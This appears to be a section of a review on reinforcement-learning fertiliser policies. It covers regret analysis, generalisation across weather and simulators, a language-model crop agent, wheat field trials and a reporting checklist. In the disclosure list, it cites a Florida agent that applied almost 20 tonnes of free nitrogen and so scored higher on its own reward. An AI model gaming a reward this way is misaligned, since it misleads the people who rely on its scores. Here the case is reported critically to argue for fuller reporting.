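A network can follow its weights perfectly and still be given the wrong ones. Designers can start by reporting the values of λ at which the choice changes. On the menu, D replaces E at λ = 0.286, B replaces D at 1.455 and A replaces B at 4. Someone who estimates λ at 0.8 can be wrong by a good deal in either direction and D will still be the right choice. Someone who estimates it at 0.3 should check again, because a slightly lower value would change the choice to E.

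*Regret* is the best policy's score minus the chosen policy's score, both calculated at the true exchange rate and measured here in tonnes of grain per hectare. As λ varies, the chosen policy's score follows a straight line and the best score follows a convex curve, so regret is always largest at one end of the range.

| Policy | Regret at λ = 0.2 | Regret at λ = 2 | Regret at λ = 3 | Worst regret, 0.2 to 2 | Worst regret, 0.2 to 3 |
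|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| E | 0.00 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 3.00 | 5.50 |

If the true exchange rate is between 0.2 and 2, D is the safest single policy, with a worst regret of 0.6 tonnes. If the range extends to 3, C becomes the safest. C isn't the best policy at any exchange rate, but it is never very far behind the best one. A farm can lower its worst regret further by mixing policies. For the range from 0.2 to 2, using D on 76% of the land and B on the rest reduces it to 0.45 tonnes.

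Worst regret doesn't account for how likely each rate is, so an extreme value that hardly anyone believes can have too much influence. It also depends on accurate outcome estimates. If D emitted 3.0 kg of N2O instead of 2.6, it would be the best policy only between λ = 0.40 and 1.00, and C would be the best from 1.00 to 1.14. With an N2O model as uncertain as the one trained on the Michigan samples, an error of that size would be hard to rule out.

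### Unfamiliar weather and faulty readings

An agent that trains on the same weather every season can memorise when rain falls instead of learning how to respond to it. In *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management*, Balderas, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that several earlier studies of simulated maize, including the one by Tao and colleagues, trained agents on fixed weather. They therefore used random weather to compare PPO with DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. PPO did better when fertilising and irrigating were separate tasks, while DQN did better when one agent had to do both.

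Training on random past weather may not prepare an agent for a changed climate. In *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (2024), a fixed fertiliser policy coped with small shifts in climate but needed retraining for extreme weather.

Sensors add another source of error. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* reports that noise in temperature readings reduced simulated economic returns by 11.9% and noise in rainfall readings by 7.1%, while noise in soil moisture readings had a negligible effect. Farmers can use this kind of test to see which instruments are worth paying more for.

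Checking a whole front under new conditions takes more work, because every soil or climate has its own best front. Teoh and colleagues scale each objective to its range, then divide a general agent's hypervolume in an environment by that of the best known front there. Where the true front is unknown, they build one from agents trained specifically for that environment. A ratio of 1 would mean that the general agent's hypervolume matched that of the best known front. They tested eight algorithms, and the best one in each domain achieved a typical ratio of 0.66 in landing a spacecraft, 0.56 and 0.28 with two simulated robots, and only 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. On a Mario stage left out of training, the ratios were close to zero.

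Even these ratios can overstate an agent's ability. The best algorithm scored 0.37 in a maze with lava, but in the maze room that Teoh and colleagues examined, its agent wandered at random and crossed the goals by chance. Baja and colleagues' wheat agent did badly on sandy soil, which suggests that crop policies have similar trouble with new conditions.

Training for several objectives can also help an agent to adapt. On a one-legged hopping robot, several multi-objective agents outperformed a single-objective agent on the reward that the single-objective agent was trained on. The best weights favoured speed on normal ground, where the robot leaned forward, and balanced speed against height on slippery ground, where it stayed upright. The single-objective agent had learned one gait for all conditions. However, someone has to find the right weights for each condition, and here the researchers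 picked the best result after seeing the scores.

### AgriManager: one model for three simulators

An ordinary policy network takes a fixed list of measurements as input and selects from a fixed list of actions, so it can't run on a farm that has different sensors or no irrigation. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a small open language model, Qwen3-4B, in the crop simulators DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles. At each decision, a prompt lists the current measurements, the available actions and the formula for the objective, and the model outputs an action such as a dose of nitrogen.

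The team trained each version three times and tested on 6,278 cases kept out of the training data. Most scores use a scale on which doing nothing earns 0 and following a fixed set of agronomic rules earns 1. The rules are easy to beat, since the language model did so on nearly every WOFOST test before any training.

**New weather, crops and prices.** The team trained the language model on chickpeas and potatoes in ordinary weather, then tested it in drought, heat, cold and heavy rain. It earned more profit than an ordinary PPO network, by the equivalent of 1.2 to 3.5 tonnes of crop per hectare. But the team had let PPO learn from each batch of experience only once, to match the language model. When they allowed eight passes, a single PPO run beat the language model on nine of the ten weather tests. PPO with eight passes also did better on new crops when training had covered four or eight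 crops. The evidence is therefore stronger for the language model's flexibility than for its superiority on a fixed task.

Asking the model to reason briefly before acting made training more stable. Without this step, it often learned to do nothing, because every input costs money before it produces any crop. The training method compares four attempts at the same season, so the model learns nothing when all four attempts are to do nothing. One run with a different language model showed the opposite pattern, so reasoning may not help in general.

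**Different measurements and actions.** Renaming the measurements, or replacing their names with letters and a glossary, did little harm. Removing the soil nutrient and moisture readings reduced the average score to 0.94, compared with 4.4 to 5.4 for all the other variants. Without these readings, the model was slightly worse on average than before training. Noise in the soil moisture readings had a negligible effect, but a noisy reading still carries some information, and this test also removed the nutrient readings.

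The model transferred better to a menu of nitrogen and water when a single training menu had included both. When the two had appeared only in separate training menus, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Changing the menu also changed which resources the simulated crop had in unlimited supply, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

The team trained one version of the model only for yield and another for yield, profit and careful use of water. They tested both on those three objectives and on a new one that neither was trained for, nutrient stewardship, which penalises excess fertiliser and unsuitable soil nutrient levels at the end of the season. Both versions beat the untrained model on all four objectives in every training run. On nutrient stewardship, the version trained on three objectives scored 0.55 higher than the yield-only version, a small margin when scores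 ranged from 3.9 to 6.2.

This is encouraging for users whose priorities change, but all four objectives reward a good crop, and none directly penalises leaching or N2O. A model could score well on each by growing the crop sensibly, without responding much to the written objective, so a controllability test would be useful.

**New simulators.** A simulator stands in for a real field, so moving a policy from one simulator to another is an easy way to test how it might cope with the move to a farm. The table gives scores for maize profit. The combined version had trained on all three simulators, but never on the combination of simulator, actions and objective used in the test.

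| Test simulator | Untrained model | Trained on one other simulator | Combined training | Trained on the test simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.31 to 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| WOFOST | 2.33 to 2.35 | 1.94 to 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| Cycles | 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Training on one other simulator gave worse results on WOFOST and Cycles than no training. The improvement on DSSAT is overstated because the untrained model's answers there were never in the required format, so it scored as if it had done nothing. Combined training achieved 86% of the specialist's gain on DSSAT but scored slightly below the untrained model on WOFOST and Cycles.

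Gui and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from differences in how the simulated crops grow, which the prompt doesn't describe. They can't separate this from the other changes, since each simulator also has its own measurements, actions and weather. The Cycles results also cover only 13 years of weather at one site. Still, if a policy learned on one maize model transfers poorly to another, we can't assume it will transfer well to real maize.

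### What real fields add

Field trials of fertiliser policies trained by reinforcement learning seem to be rare, if there are any. *The New Agronomists* (2024), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning for maize, evaluates its policies in simulation, and they are not intended for immediate use on farms. *NDRL* (2025) uses field data from 2023 and 2024 to calibrate and validate a cotton simulator, but optimises the water and nitrogen schedule inside the simulator.

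In *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025), Arya and Lin test their algorithm by replaying maize trials from the US Midwest. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the nitrogen rates that researchers had applied at a site and receives only the yield from those plots. The yields are real, but a replay can test only doses that somebody tried, so it could not evaluate a weekly policy whose timing nobody had used.

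The most informative recent trials, on winter wheat in England, tested nitrogen recommendations from a machine-learning model that did not use reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, trained the model on decades of experiments to predict how yield responds to nitrogen, then used it to recommend the most profitable dose. In 2023–24, an early version recommended 18% more nitrogen than standard practice, but yield did not increase. The table shows results from the next two seasons on two commercial farms, which used a different field each year.

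| Season and farm | Nitrogen saved | Yield (t/ha), recommended | Yield (t/ha), standard | Protein (%), recommended | Protein (%), standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, first farm | 38% | 7.16 | 7.52 | 14.08 | 14.90 |
| 2024–25, second farm | 18% | 10.91 | 11.00 | 11.46 | 12.22 |
| 2025–26, first farm | 24% | 6.28 | 6.14 | 12.90 | 13.33 |
| 2025–26, second farm | 13% | 6.72 | 6.90 | 14.16 | 13.90 |

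None of the yield differences is statistically significant, though with four plots per treatment the trials could easily have missed a modest loss. Even if the largest loss was real, each of the extra 123 kg of nitrogen produced only 2.9 kg of grain, which is worth less than the nitrogen costs at any of the prices the team considered.

Millers typically want at least 13% protein. In 2024–25, protein was lower under the recommendation at all five trial sites, and significantly lower at four. The recommendation optimised yield and the cost of nitrogen, but not protein. It would have looked successful in a simulation with the same two objectives. Field trials can therefore reveal an objective that the designers left out.

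The team also measured N2O at three university sites in 2024–25. Emissions were slightly lower under the recommendation at two of them and 59% higher at the third, but none of the differences is significant. Emissions at the third site varied so much between plots that a difference needed to be almost as large as the average under standard practice to be significant. Reliably detecting a 20% cut there, as in the simulated maize study of N2O penalties, would take about 200 plots per treatment instead of six. The trials therefore can't show whether using less nitrogen reduced emissions.

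In 2025–26, growers could ask for changes during the season. A language model proposed a revised schedule within the original nitrogen total, and an agronomist reviewed it. The team recorded 18 reasons for changes, of which 17 were practical, such as waterlogged soil, a spreader that couldn't handle a large dose, a tight budget or the need for a late dose to raise protein. The other was an error by the language model, which treated milling wheat as animal feed until the agronomist intervened. Simulated agents can usually fertilise at any time, so designers could make training more realistic by blocking field access in wet weeks and limiting the size of each dose.

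### What to disclose

Anyone deciding whether to use a learned fertiliser policy needs enough information to repeat these checks. A report on such a system should give:

- The yield, fertiliser, water, leaching and N2O of every policy in physical units, with N2O and N2O-N kept apart. A reward alone can mislead. In a table in *CROPS* (2024), the Florida agent that applied almost 20 tonnes of free nitrogen scores 26% higher than the baseline on its own reward.
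- The weights or limits, who chose them, the points at which another policy becomes the best choice and the worst regret over a stated range.
- The reference point for any hypervolume, the range of weights for any expected utility and a plot of each outcome against its weight.
- The number of training runs, the rule for choosing which one to report, and the seasons, soils and sites reserved for testing.
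- The results of standard practice and a few simple schedules in the same seasons.
- Any known effects that the reward leaves out, such as grain protein or leaching after harvest, and which results someone has measured in a real field.
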